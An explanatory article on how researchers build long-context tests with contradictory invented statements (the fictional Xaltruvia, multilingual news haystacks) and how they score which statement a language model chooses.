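# How language models choose between conflicting statements in long documents, and how the choice is measured

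## The experiment and its origins

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often have to answer questions from documents that disagree with one another. To learn what decides the answer, researchers insert contradictory invented statements into a long text, ask a model about them, and record which version it gives. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, built a test of this kind around the invented country of Xaltruvia. The simplest version adds three statements to some 5,000 words of Wikipedia text, each naming a different capital for Xaltruvia: Dralveth, Fyrundell or Zequarith. The model receives the whole text, followed by a question asking what the capital is.

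The model may reply with only one name. It may also list two or three, perhaps noting that the text is inconsistent, or decline to answer. If it instead gives an answer with none of the three names, such as a real city, researchers call this a retrieval failure.

None of the names is correct. Xaltruvia has no capital, the invented names had no hits on Google when Kurfalı and Östling ran their experiments, and the Wikipedia articles around the statements contain no evidence for any of them. A careful human reader would report that the text gives three different capitals. If a model answers only "Fyrundell", something other than truth must explain the answer, such as how often the statement occurs, where it stands, or how the name is spelled (its surface form). Given the same document in two arrangements, Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-32B gave conflicting explanations, favoring the most recent statement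 in one case and the most repeated one in the other. Kurfalı and Östling call this case atypical because most of the models they tried did not identify the conflict at all. "Choice" and "preference" here refer to regularities in a model's output and do not imply that it deliberates.

The context is all the text that a model receives together with a question. Its length is usually given in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads. The 5,000 words around Xaltruvia come to about 7,000 tokens. Researchers call the long text the haystack and a short inserted statement that answers the question a needle. A needle about an invented entity states a pseudo-fact, which the model cannot have learned in training. Needles that give incompatible answers to the same question are called conflicting needles.

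Contradictory contexts also arise in ordinary use, largely because of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A model's training ends at some date, and retraining it whenever the world changes would cost too much. A RAG system therefore searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, adds them to the context, and has the model answer from them. The passages may have different authors and dates, so they may contradict each other.

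### From finding a fact to choosing one

The haystack experiments began with a simpler problem, in which there was one relevant statement and one right answer. By 2023 some models could accept as many as 100,000 tokens, but it was unclear how well they used them. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was usually highest when the passage was at the beginning or end of the context and lowest when it was in the middle. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, the drop could exceed 20%. At worst, the model scored below the 56.1% it achieved when answering from memory, without any passages. There were exceptions, such as Anthropic's Claude-1.3, which was nearly perfect at every length on the simpler task of looking up a random string in a long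 list.

The field took the terms "needle" and "haystack" from a test published in November 2023. In *Needle In A Haystack*, Kamradt (2023) placed a single statement (the needle) in a long text (the haystack), asked the model to retrieve it, and repeated this at many depths and text lengths. The haystack consisted of Paul Graham's essays about startups, and the needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Kamradt's result slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show results for OpenAI's GPT-4 at 15 depths and 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. GPT-4's recall began to decline in the longest texts when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down. Kamradt also tested Claude 2.1, on texts of up to 200,000 tokens, and it became less accurate as the text grew longer.

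Anthropic disputed what the second result meant in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*. The company had trained the model to avoid unsupported claims, which it believed made the model reluctant to base an answer on one sentence that was plainly out of place. The model had often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer. When Anthropic began the model's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score on the same test rose from 27% to 98%. The low score was therefore poor evidence that the model could not find the needle. Similarly, when needles conflict, a model that reports only one capital may still have found the other two.

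The single-needle test is now largely too easy for newer models. *HISA* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation needed to process long contexts, reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 in its original form retrieved the needle almost perfectly at every length and position tested. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that further training on long texts substantially reduced the weakness in the middle of the context in one of Tencent's Hunyuan models.

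Such scores somewhat overstate the models' ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the needle, which in a common version of the test is an artificial sentence about a "special magic number" that stands out sharply from its surroundings. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a study of 18 models, found that performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Because most models pass the test, it is of little use for comparing them, and it does not measure how they handle texts with more than one candidate answer.

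A later version of Kamradt's program could insert several needles, but they were compatible. In one example, each needle names one of the three most delicious pizza toppings (figs, prosciutto and goat cheese), and a good answer lists all three. Kurfalı and Östling instead used needles that contradict one another. They credit Alena Línková with compiling the first questions and needles for an earlier version of the idea. When the needles conflict, a percentage of correct answers no longer makes sense, so researchers measure which needle the model chooses and under what conditions.

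Two studies extend the approach. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) attributes each of two conflicting statements to a source, such as a newspaper or a social media user. The context is short, consisting of two small tables with no haystack. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) returns to long texts, with the two needles in different languages.

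### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the research on "knowledge conflict" differs from the Xaltruvia experiment in where the competing answers come from and what the model has to do with them.

The text in a model's context may contradict what the model learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often, but the rate also depended strongly on how the question was worded. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the plain question with a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of memorized answers by as much as 95 percentage points. A rate measured with one wording may therefore reveal little about how the model responds to others.

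Wu, Wu and Zou studied the same conflict with more realistic material in *ClashEval* (2024). They took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, and altered the answer in the document accompanying each one. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's error 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues tested five more recent frontier models on questions that all of them could answer unaided. On most of the question sets, the models followed the misleading document more than half the time. In all three studies one answer is true, so following the context can be a mistake.

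The Xaltruvia case is an **in-context conflict** (many papers say "inter-context"), in which the competing answers all appear in the text the model has just received. The user asks an ordinary question and gives no hint that anything is wrong.

**Contradiction-finding.** The contradiction may be the same here, but the model is told to report whether the document contradicts itself, and often where. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) uses ContraDoc, a collection of documents that each contain a single sentence creating a self-contradiction. In one document, Zully donated her kidney according to one sentence but never did according to another. Östling and Kurfalı cite work by Lovering and colleagues (2025), in which the best models identified about 60% of contradictory needles. Those models had been told to look for contradictions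 and could reason at length before answering. Östling and Kurfalı are interested in "mundane" tasks, where the user only wants a name. A good contradiction-finding score doesn't show how a model handles a contradiction it hasn't been warned about.

Using invented facts separates a conflict within the text from a conflict between the text and what the model learned in training. Suppose that a text gives the capital of Poland as Warsaw in one place and as Kraków in another. A model that answers "Warsaw" may have been influenced by the statement's position or repetition, but it may equally have ignored the text and answered from training. Averaging over many such questions would not solve this, because the influence of memory varies. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it was generally stronger for countries that people write about often, though this difference vanished in some of the larger models.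 *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) reports that recall can get worse when a prompt contains information that differs from the training data, so the false statement might also be harder to retrieve.

The model learned no answer about Xaltruvia in training, so both difficulties disappear. Schuster and colleagues give the same reason for using fictional people and organizations. Synthetic conflicts let them study the effect of a source separately from the effect of what the model already knew.

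The separation is not complete, however. The word "Zequarith" is not in a model's training data, but many place names are, and a model may still treat some strings of letters as likelier capitals than others. Kurfalı and Östling found that models favor certain invented names, and that these names differ between models. An experimenter who always put the same name first could therefore mistake the effect of the name for an effect of its position. To avoid this, researchers have to swap the names between positions, which is one of their main concerns when they write and place the statements.

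### Contradictions in real collections

The best available figure for how often a model would meet a conflict like this outside an experiment comes from Wikipedia, which many RAG systems use as a source. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues drew 700 individual facts at random from the English edition as of November 1, 2024. For each fact, a system combining a language model with a search tool looked for contradicting information elsewhere in the encyclopedia. It flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed that 23 of them were contradicted.

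The 23 confirmed cases make up 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The researchers call this rate a lower bound because their system may have missed contradictions. The exact rate is also uncertain because there are so few confirmed cases. Even the low end of the interval would mean about 37.6 million contradicted facts across the encyclopedia.

One of their examples concerns the French duchy of Châtellerault. François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, received the title in 1515, but a table in another article gives the year of his birth as the date the title was created. Many real contradictions are of this sort. In a larger set of inconsistencies that the same researchers collected, more than half were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one. Such contradictions are harder to spot than three different capitals for one country.

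The 3.3% rate applies to facts in the encyclopedia, not to answers. A contradiction affects an answer only if both versions appear in the same context and the question depends on the point where they differ. None of these studies has measured how often that happens. It probably happens more often than it would by chance, since a RAG system selects passages because they concern the same subject.

In *Conflict Blindness*, a 2026 talk, Kurfalı uses the title phrase for cases in which a model receives incompatible evidence in its context and gives a single answer without revealing the conflict. He distinguishes this from hallucination, by which he means an answer that the context does not support. Suppose a system retrieves both passages about Châtellerault and a user asks when the title was created. If the model answers 1530, it has hallucinated, because neither passage contains that year. If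 it answers 1492 and mentions no disagreement, one passage supports the answer, but the user never learns that the other gives 1515. Software that checks answers by looking for a supporting sentence would reject 1530 and accept 1492. An answer of 1515 would be correct but still conflict-blind if it didn't mention that the sources disagreed.

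## Writing the conflicting statements and placing them in the text

A model could pick one of Wikipedia's two dates for Châtellerault for many reasons. One date is in a table, the two articles have different subjects, and the model may have seen either date in training. To separate these explanations, researchers write the contradiction themselves, so that the conflicting statements differ only in ways the researchers have chosen. They pick a question, invent its subject and the conflicting answers, and check that nobody already uses the invented names. Then they choose a text, insert the statements, and build similar texts without a contradiction for comparison. Most of these steps rule out some explanation, but most also make the test less like ordinary reading.

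### Questions and invented names

For the statements to conflict, the question must have only one correct answer. Kurfalı and Östling used three questions: what the capital of Xaltruvia is (geography), which treaty resolved the Xaltruvian conflict (history), and which genus Xaltruvia is classified in (biology). Only the biology question fully rules out a second answer, because an organism belongs to one genus. South Africa has three capitals, and more than one treaty can help end a war.

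All three questions share the answers Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith. If a model favors Zequarith as a treaty but not as a capital, the spelling cannot be the whole explanation, because it is the same in both cases. Reusing names also makes the questions somewhat strange, since Xaltruvia is a country in one question and a living thing in another, and "Dralveth" doesn't look much like the Latin name of a genus.

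Kurfalı and Östling repeated the experiment on four of their models with a second set of names, Fenvirox, Vrenzalik and Qorandel, to check whether their results depended on the names. They also used that set for questions about the currency of an invented country, Ortazea, and the winner of its football league. In a final version, they asked who won the Eurovision Song Contest in 2025, with France, Sweden and Italy as the options. Models may draw on what they learned about earlier contests when the countries are real, so this version was less controlled, but it tested whether the main patterns held with familiar names. They broadly did, especially the advantage of repeated statements.

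Östling and Kurfalı (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 generate the names for their experiment, then searched the web for them by hand. They accepted names that were "very rare or unused", a slightly looser standard than no hits at all. The rival answers are people with the surnames Delcroft, Quellman and Pikehart, who are connected with things that have names such as Cinderfax and Brovencia. The first name stays the same within a question, so the rival answers differ only in surname. The four first names are John, Paul, George and Richard, which the researchers describe as typical of men from 1940s Liverpool. They list as a limitation that every name is male and sounds English. In their printed example, the names stay in Latin letters even inside Chinese sentences, where they probably stand out more than in English ones.

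A random code is a simpler way to rule out answers from memory. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses a single needle, a sentence that gives a secret passphrase of five random letters and digits, and changes the passphrase for every sample. This also prevents a bias toward one particular string from building up over the experiment. Such a bias does build up with three fixed names, but researchers can then measure it, which was one of Kurfalı and Östling's aims. A passphrase is also easy to spot in the middle of an old novel.

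### The 2025 build: three statements in a Wikipedia article

Each haystack in the 2025 experiment comes from one long Wikipedia article. Kurfalı and Östling cut the text at the sentence boundary nearest to 5,000 words, a length that every model in the study could accept. For each question they used one article on a related subject and one on an unrelated subject. These were "Capital city" and an article on the 2012 Formula One season for the geography question, "Treaty" and "Rock music" for the history question, and "Species" and an article on the euro area crisis for the biology question.

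This lets them test whether the surrounding topic changes how strongly a statement influences the model. But with only one article in each role, they cannot fully separate the effect of the topic from the effects of the article's other features. "Capital city" probably contains many more names of capitals than a report on a racing season, and it also differs in style. Either difference could be mistaken for an effect of relatedness.

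The needles in one haystack differ in the name, the order in which they appear, and the number of copies (one, two or five). All copies of one needle come before the next needle, so their order is always clear. Repeated claims in real text are rarely grouped this way. For example, a claim that spreads through the news appears in several articles, with rival claims in between.

The place of the needles in the text, or layout, takes seven forms.

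| Layout | Where the three needles stand |
|---|---|
| Beginning, sequential | One after another at the start |
| Beginning, 5% apart | Near the start, with 5% of the text between neighbors |
| Middle, sequential | Together around the midpoint |
| Middle, 5% apart | At 45%, 50% and 55% of the text |
| End, sequential | One after another at the end |
| End, 5% apart | Near the end, with 5% of the text between neighbors |
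| Even | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the text |

In a text of 5,000 words, 5% is about 250 words, or a few paragraphs. The layouts separate a needle's order among its rivals from its place in the text. In an end layout, the first needle comes before its rivals but after most of the article. An experiment with only the even layout could not show whether a model favored the third needle because it was the last of the three or because it came late in the text.

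*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) places two needles differently. The main needle is always at the midpoint, while the second moves between the start, the end and two points in between. Any change in the answer then comes from moving one statement, but the design cannot show what happens when the main needle is at the start or the end. Its contradictory needle also conflicts with general knowledge, not with the other needle, so only the placement applies to the Xaltruvia case.

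Kurfalı said in his 2026 talk that the 2025 experiment had 1,764 configurations. That total is consistent with the original paper, in which Kurfalı and Östling report that Google's model Gemma-2-9b named exactly one needle in 1,732 replies, or 98.2%.

Neither the paper nor the talk shows the multiplication, but most of it follows from the design. Three names can stand in three places in six different orders. With three questions, two kinds of surrounding text and seven layouts, this gives

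3 × 2 × 7 × 6 = 252

haystacks for each pattern of repetition. Dividing 1,764 by 252 leaves exactly seven patterns. If each needle could independently have one, two or five copies, there would be 27 patterns and 6,804 haystacks, so the researchers must have left most of them out. They do mention that the number of configurations grows drastically with each addition and that their resources were limited.

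The seven patterns are most likely one in which each of the three needles appears once, and six in which one needle has two or five copies while the other two have one each. But there would also be seven if the other six patterns were the different ways of assigning one, two and five copies to the three needles. The difference affects how to interpret the results, because under the second scheme a needle with two copies always competes against one with five.

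Under either scheme, every name appears equally often in first, second and third place, so the effect of the name can be measured separately from the effect of position. This balance is the main reason for building many haystacks from a small amount of source material.

### The 2026 build: two statements in the news

A sentence about the capital of Xaltruvia is out of place in an article about Formula One. Anthropic objected to the single-needle test because a model may be reluctant to rely on a sentence that does not belong, and the same objection applies here. Östling and Kurfalı tried to avoid this problem by placing their statements in news articles on related subjects.

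The questions fall into four categories: the original lead vocalist of a band, the editor of a newspaper, the CEO of a company and the chairman of an organization. Each category has two sentence templates, each assigned to a specific paragraph of a specific article. In one article about the entertainment industry, a sentence begins "John Delcroft, the original lead vocalist of Cinderfax, praised Rondell's work". In another, a John with a different surname, also introduced as Cinderfax's original lead vocalist, mourns the songwriter Brett James.

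Each sentence mentions who sang for Cinderfax only in passing, to identify the person who is commenting. News articles routinely do this, and a human reader could easily miss the contradiction, especially with thousands of words between the two sentences. The 2026 build is therefore a more realistic test than the 2025 one, and probably a harder one.

It is also less strict in places. A band has one original lead vocalist (leaving duos aside), but newspapers, companies and organizations replace their leaders, so a reader who finds two editors in two articles might suppose that one succeeded the other. The templates also differ in tone. One newspaper editor calls the events in the article a tragic story, while the rival editor calls an accident "highly entertaining", which is unusual in a news report. Each surname appears in both sentences equally often, so the difference in tone does not favor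 any surname overall, though it could still determine individual answers.

The haystack contains up to 34 articles, with about 25,000 words in total. They come from Wikinews, the investigative outlet ProPublica and transcripts of the broadcast *Democracy Now!*, all of which publish under Creative Commons licenses. The researchers inserted their sentences only into the Wikinews articles, because the other sources' licenses don't permit rewriting. They used Google Translate to translate the articles from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, after first trying an open translation model that proved too poor in some of the languages. Translation keeps the content the same in every language, which a collection of native news reports could not do. But the Russian and Turkish texts are therefore machine translations of mostly American news, and a model may treat them differently from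 articles by Russian or Turkish journalists.

Each haystack uses one or two of the five languages. The article around a needle is always in the same language as the needle. In a haystack with two languages, the experimenters randomly assign each remaining article to one of them with equal probability and shuffle the order of all the articles. The random numbers depend only on the question category and the pair of surnames, so for a given category and pair, the articles are in the same order whichever languages the experimenters choose. They can therefore compare haystacks that differ only in which statement is in which language (contrastive pairs).

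The experiment uses haystacks of 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 words. The longest contains 34 articles, averaging roughly 700 words each, so the shortest has room for little besides the two articles with the needles. In a longer haystack, a model has to search further and there is more irrelevant news around the answer. The researchers count the words in English, before translation, and the same articles may come to a different number of tokens in Russian or Chinese. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* measures its texts in characters rather than tokens because each model divides text into tokens differently.

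The number of haystacks follows from three choices. There are four categories. There are nine ordered pairs of surnames, since any of the three can stand in the first sentence and any of the three in the second. Likewise there are 25 ordered pairs of languages. Together they give

4 × 9 × 25 = 900

haystacks. In six of the nine surname pairs the names differ, which creates a conflict, and in 20 of the 25 language pairs the languages differ. The 900 haystacks therefore divide into four groups.

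| | Two languages (20 pairs) | One language (5 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Different surnames (6 pairs) | 4 × 6 × 20 = 480 | 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 |
| Same surname (3 pairs) | 4 × 3 × 20 = 240 | 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 |

Östling and Kurfalı report the same totals, but two of their printed formulas give different numbers. One uses 15 as the number of ordered language pairs, which is the number of unordered pairs and would give 540 haystacks. The other calculates the number of bilingual haystacks with matching surnames as 4·6·10·2, which is 480 rather than 240. The second factor should be 3, because there are only three such surname pairs. These errors do not affect the results, since the totals match the design.

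The main part of the experiment uses the 480 bilingual conflicting haystacks. The researchers ask each model the question about each haystack in all five languages, which gives 2,400 answers per model at each length.

### Texts without a contradiction

If a model gives neither surname, the contradiction may have confused it, or it may be bad at finding names in Turkish news. The experimenter can tell these explanations apart using the 60 haystacks with one language and one surname. These contain the same articles and sentence templates, but their two statements agree. Both name, for instance, Paul Quellman as the editor.

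Each combination of text language and question language has 12 such attempts, one for every category and surname. Östling and Kurfalı found that every model answered all 12 correctly in at least one language, usually English or Chinese, though some models did poorly in others.

Twelve attempts make a coarse check, because a model that could find only 78% of such names would still get all 12 right about one time in 20. The control is also slightly easier than the main task, because the right answer appears twice in the text, while each answer in a conflicting haystack appears only once. The control can therefore detect a model that cannot handle a language at all, but it can miss a moderate weakness. The researchers did not further analyze the 240 haystacks with two languages and one surname, which could have tested whether mixing languages makes retrieval harder.

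Kurfalı and Östling describe no texts of this kind for the 2025 experiment. The omission matters less there because the haystacks are short and in English, and because the study's main measure compares the three names with one another whether or not the model would have produced any of them. But without such texts, readers can't tell how often each model would have found the capital of Xaltruvia if the text had named only one.

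Another way to make a control is to start from a conflicting text and remove the disagreement. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* to study whether a model's internal activity differs when the evidence conflicts. For a question with one true passage and two false ones, they kept only the true passage. The remaining text is consistent and about the same subject, but it is also shorter, so some of the difference in activity might be due to length. Replacing Quellman with Delcroft, by contrast, leaves the length almost unchanged.

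### Altered records, rebuttals and lookalikes

The haystack builds insert new sentences into existing text. Other researchers produce the conflict by copying a passage and changing something in it.

Schuster and colleagues began with 373 entities from NeoQA, an existing collection of fictional people, buildings, events, products and other entities. Each entity has a table of attributes. The table for a woman named Sarah Kim, for example, includes her height, profession and nationality ("Evendese"). The researchers copied an entity's table and changed one attribute. In one pair of tables, Sarah Kim's date of birth is October 15, 1986 in the first and August 14, 1987 in the second.

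They created the new values in three ways:

- They changed most numbers by up to 20%, years by up to 30 years, and exact dates by up to 365 days.
- For attributes with few possible values, such as eye color, they drew from a list that a language model had proposed and they had checked.
- For attributes that depend on the rest of the record, such as a profession that has to suit a person's education, they had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B write alternatives.

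One of the researchers then read every alternative and removed highly implausible ones, such as a married child. They also removed proper names that have an article in the English Wikipedia. They left gender and spouse unchanged because these interact strongly with other attributes. This produced 7,440 pairs of tables.

Pairs like these control for more variables than any haystack test does. The two versions have the same style and nearly the same length, and no long text separates them, so a model will almost certainly find both. Any preference it shows should come from the value itself, the order of the tables, or something the experimenters add, such as the name of a source.

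Schuster and colleagues also tested whether the altered values were as believable as the originals. With no sources named, the 13 models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. These rates are averages, so the models may still have favored the altered value in some pairs and the original in others. The presentation is artificial, because few users would give a model two nearly identical tables and ask about the only row in which they differ.

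Yang and colleagues criticize changing one value for a different reason. They argue that swapping a name without changing the surrounding text makes a shallow contradiction that lies only in the words. In real disputes, each side brings its own evidence. Most of the 5,781 items in their dataset keep texts from earlier collections, but about 30% contain new text that GPT-5 helped to write. For scientific claims, GPT-5 received the original evidence and wrote rebuttals in a matching style. Its instructions ruled out simply adding "not" and suggested citing different methods or considering other variables.

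In one example, the original evidence reports that the diabetes drug metformin helps established lung scarring in mice to heal, through an enzyme called AMPK. A rebuttal by GPT-5 reports that activating AMPK did not help in cells from the lungs of patients with pulmonary fibrosis. The rebuttal reads like science, but a treatment can work in mice and fail in human cells, so the two statements are compatible, although the dataset labels the second one false. This is the weakness of the method, because the more freely a model may argue against a claim, the harder it is to be sure that the model has contradicted the claim. Yang and colleagues had two people relabel every item in which the added text might have changed the right answer. They considered such a change unlikely for the rebuttals and checked a sample of 30% of them.

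Rebuttals also introduce differences that changing a name avoids. People wrote the original evidence and a model wrote the rebuttal, and Schuster and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that models tended to prefer text written by language models. The amount of detail also matters. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false statement about a real country's capital, first as a single line and then as a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. The longer version made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. Their conflict was between the text and the model's memory, but a detailed rebuttal could have the same advantage over a one-line claim, which would mix the effect of the writing with the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

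*EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test of how models handle flawed search results in companies, takes an intermediate approach. A language model rewrites correct passages, changing specific facts such as numbers, dates or names, and must list each point of conflict and the passage it contradicts. The list makes the conflicts easier to check than those in freely written rebuttals. But one version is correct from the start, as in the dataset of Yang and colleagues, so the test can measure accuracy but is less suited to measuring preference between equally valid statements.

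In an older test, *LV-Eval*, Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2024) inserted "confusing facts" into texts of up to 256,000 words, but took care that these did not contradict the original. GPT-4 first wrote sentences resembling the fact that answered the question. When it wrote that Albert Einstein was an Italian astronomer, a human editor changed the name to Albert Beverley. The researchers then inserted the sentence at a random place in the text. Because the new sentence was no longer about Einstein, the question still had only one right answer, and the model did not have to choose between conflicting statements.

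Yuan and colleagues also replaced key words throughout the texts and questions so that models could not rely on memory. This only partly worked. Without seeing any text, the model Yi-6B-200k scored 16.1 points on one set of questions before the replacements and 6.1 after. Entirely invented entities like Xaltruvia are meant to bring that score to zero.

The lookalike sentences lowered scores even though they were compatible with the truth. On one set of English questions with texts of 16,000 words, the score of ChatGLM3-6B-32k fell from 41.5 to 32.0, and the scores of five other models fell by 0.5 to 4.9 points. A second statement can therefore interfere with retrieval just by resembling the first. The same may be true of conflicting needles, which resemble each other closely. Separating the effect of resemblance from that of contradiction would require haystacks with similar but compatible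 statements, such as that John Delcroft sang for Cinderfax and John Quellman sang for Noiseweld. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 build includes any.

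## Asking the question and scoring the answer

Once the haystack is ready, the experimenter adds a question and has to decide what counts as the model's choice. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The experimenter can therefore compare the probabilities of the candidate names before the model writes anything, or read the finished answer. Some researchers instead offer lettered options and compare the probabilities of the letters.

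The prompt around the question also varies. Kurfalı and Östling used the same template for every model, with only the haystack, the question and the word "Answer:". In the 2026 experiment, Östling and Kurfalı sent chat models a single message with the haystack, a blank line and the question, and kept the "Answer:" ending for models without chat training. They also asked for only the full name, which leaves little room to mention a conflict.

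Both experiments used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, or the nearest equivalent setting. This makes the answers repeatable, or nearly so, but it hides how close each choice was. The text is the same whether the probabilities of the top two tokens are 51% and 49% or 99% and 1%.

### Comparing the probabilities of the names

Kurfalı and Östling based their main results on probabilities. For each haystack, they computed how likely the model was to continue the prompt with each of the three names. A name usually consists of several tokens, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if "Fyrundell" is two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.1 and the second a probability of 0.5 after the first, the name has a probability of 0.05.

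They then normalized the results, dividing each name's probability by the sum for all three:

p(x | c) = P(x | c) / [P(x₁ | c) + P(x₂ | c) + P(x₃ | c)]

Here c is the prompt, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three names, and x is any one of them. P is the probability that the model itself assigns, and p is the name's share after normalizing. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Continuation after "Answer:" | Probability in the model | Share after normalizing |
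|---|---|---|
| Dralveth | 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Fyrundell | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.50 |
| Zequarith | 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Anything else | 0.90 | left out |

Fyrundell has the largest share, so it counts as the model's choice. The method gives a result for every haystack, and the shares show small changes. If a second copy of the Zequarith statement raised that name's share from 0.30 to 0.45, the experimenter would see the effect even if Fyrundell still had the largest share.

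The last row shows the drawback of normalizing. The missing 0.90 might belong to a real city, to a sentence that begins "The capital of Xaltruvia is", or to a warning that the text names three capitals. A second model with probabilities of 0.18, 0.45 and 0.27 would have the same shares, even though it would begin its answer with one of the three names nine times as often. Normalized probabilities therefore can't show a retrieval failure or whether the model would have pointed out the conflict.

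Names with more tokens may also be at a disadvantage, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. The effect may be small here, since a model that has started to copy a name from the text can often finish it with near certainty. Some researchers average the logarithm of the probability over the tokens, as *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) does for multiple-choice answers. Averaging can change which name scores higher. If Fyrundell had two tokens and Zequarith three, we would compare the square root of 0.05 (about 0.22) with the cube root of 0.03 (about 0.31), and Zequarith would score higher.

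Kurfalı and Östling scored the exact sequence of tokens and mention no correction for length. Because each name appears equally often in each position, any disadvantage to longer names should mainly distort the estimated effect of the name and affect the estimates for position and repetition much less.

### Reading the written answer

The written answer is what a user would see, but someone has to classify it. Kurfalı and Östling used three labels:

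- **Single:** the answer mentions exactly one of the names.
- **Mixed:** it mentions more than one as a plausible answer.
- **Refused:** the model declines to answer, expresses uncertainty, or says that the information is unavailable.

They do not explain how they would have labeled an answer that confidently named a real city.

The 2026 experiment uses a simpler scheme, which records whether an answer contains both surnames, one or neither. Because they had thousands of answers to classify, Östling and Kurfalı used an automatic rule that if both names appear, the model has probably detected the conflict. The rule could misclassify an answer that says the articles disagree without giving either name, which would count as a retrieval failure. It could also misclassify an answer that lists Delcroft and Quellman as if the band had two original singers, which would count as detecting the conflict.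 Östling and Kurfalı read some of the outputs and found no exceptions to the rule.

Searching for fixed strings can work badly with other material. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had to identify which option a model chose in its replies to survey questions. String matching was right 55% of the time, while a language model they trained on about 1,000 hand-labeled replies was right 99% of the time. Invented surnames are easier to score by string matching because a name like "Pikehart" is unlikely to appear in an answer by accident.

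### Offering lettered options

Schuster and colleagues turned the question into a multiple-choice test. Their prompt contains the two conflicting tables, the question, the two values as options A and B, and an instruction to answer only with the correct letter. They take the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" and normalize them as above. Each answer is now a single token, so the lengths of the competing values no longer matter.

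When the tables had no sources, many of the 13 models strongly favored one answer letter, whatever it stood for. Table A always came before table B, and option A before option B, so this could be a preference for a letter, for a table's position or for an option's position. To cancel it out, Schuster and colleagues ran each of their 7,440 pairs in both orders, for a total of 14,880 prompts.

Suppose a model is asked whether Sarah Kim was born in 1986 or 1987, and it gives 1986 a share of 0.35 when 1986 is option A and 0.75 when it is option B. The average is 0.55, a slight preference for 1986. The model favors option B more strongly, giving it 0.65 in the first order and 0.75 in the second, an average of 0.70. An experimenter who used only the first order would conclude that the model prefers 1987.

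Results from this method could also depend on the letters or the wording of the instruction. When Schuster and colleagues replaced A and B with 1 and 2, 12 of the 13 models still ranked the source types in the same order. With a reworded instruction, 10 did.

Offering only two options also forces the model to choose between answers that the text supports equally well. When the researchers added a third option, "Can't be answered", to the prompts without sources, Qwen2.5-32B gave it an average probability of 59.4% and OLMo-2-7B gave it 0.2%, a difference that can't be seen with only two options.

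### How often the methods agree

Kurfalı and Östling scored eight open models on the same haystacks in two ways, by probabilities and by written answers. They then checked how often the most probable name matched the name in the written answer, or the first name if the answer mentioned several. On average, the two methods gave the same needle in 67.9% of cases.

| Model | Same needle under both methods |
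|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.1% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.7% |
| Gemma-2-27b | 89.0% |

Two unrelated methods that each chose the three names equally often would agree a third of the time, so the lowest figures show little agreement beyond chance. Refusals explain little of the disagreement for Qwen2.5-3B, which wrote a single name in 94% of its answers. In most mismatches, the two methods clearly picked different names.

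Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen model did no better than the smallest. Training might contribute, because the paper lists the Qwen models as base versions, without the further training to follow instructions that the Gemma and Llama models had. But Llama-3.2-3B had that training and still agreed only 54.8% of the time. The way an answer begins might also contribute. If a model first writes "The capital of Xaltruvia is", it chooses the name after those words, but the researchers measured the probabilities directly after "Answer:". They did not test either explanation.

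For nearly half the haystacks, the name that Qwen2.5-3B "prefers" by probability differs from the one it would give a user. A claim that a model prefers a certain needle is therefore incomplete without an account of how the preference was measured.

Kurfalı and Östling reply that both methods show the same general tendencies, even when individual choices differ. They repeated their statistical analysis on the written answers that contained a single name, and concluded that the effects of repetition, position and name mostly point in the same direction as in the original analysis, though their sizes vary.

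Their odds ratios support this well for repetition. An odds ratio is the factor by which a property multiplies the odds that the model chooses a needle. For a needle with five copies instead of one, the ratio across all eight models ranges from 2.34 to 63.05 for probabilities and from 5.9 to 181 for written answers.

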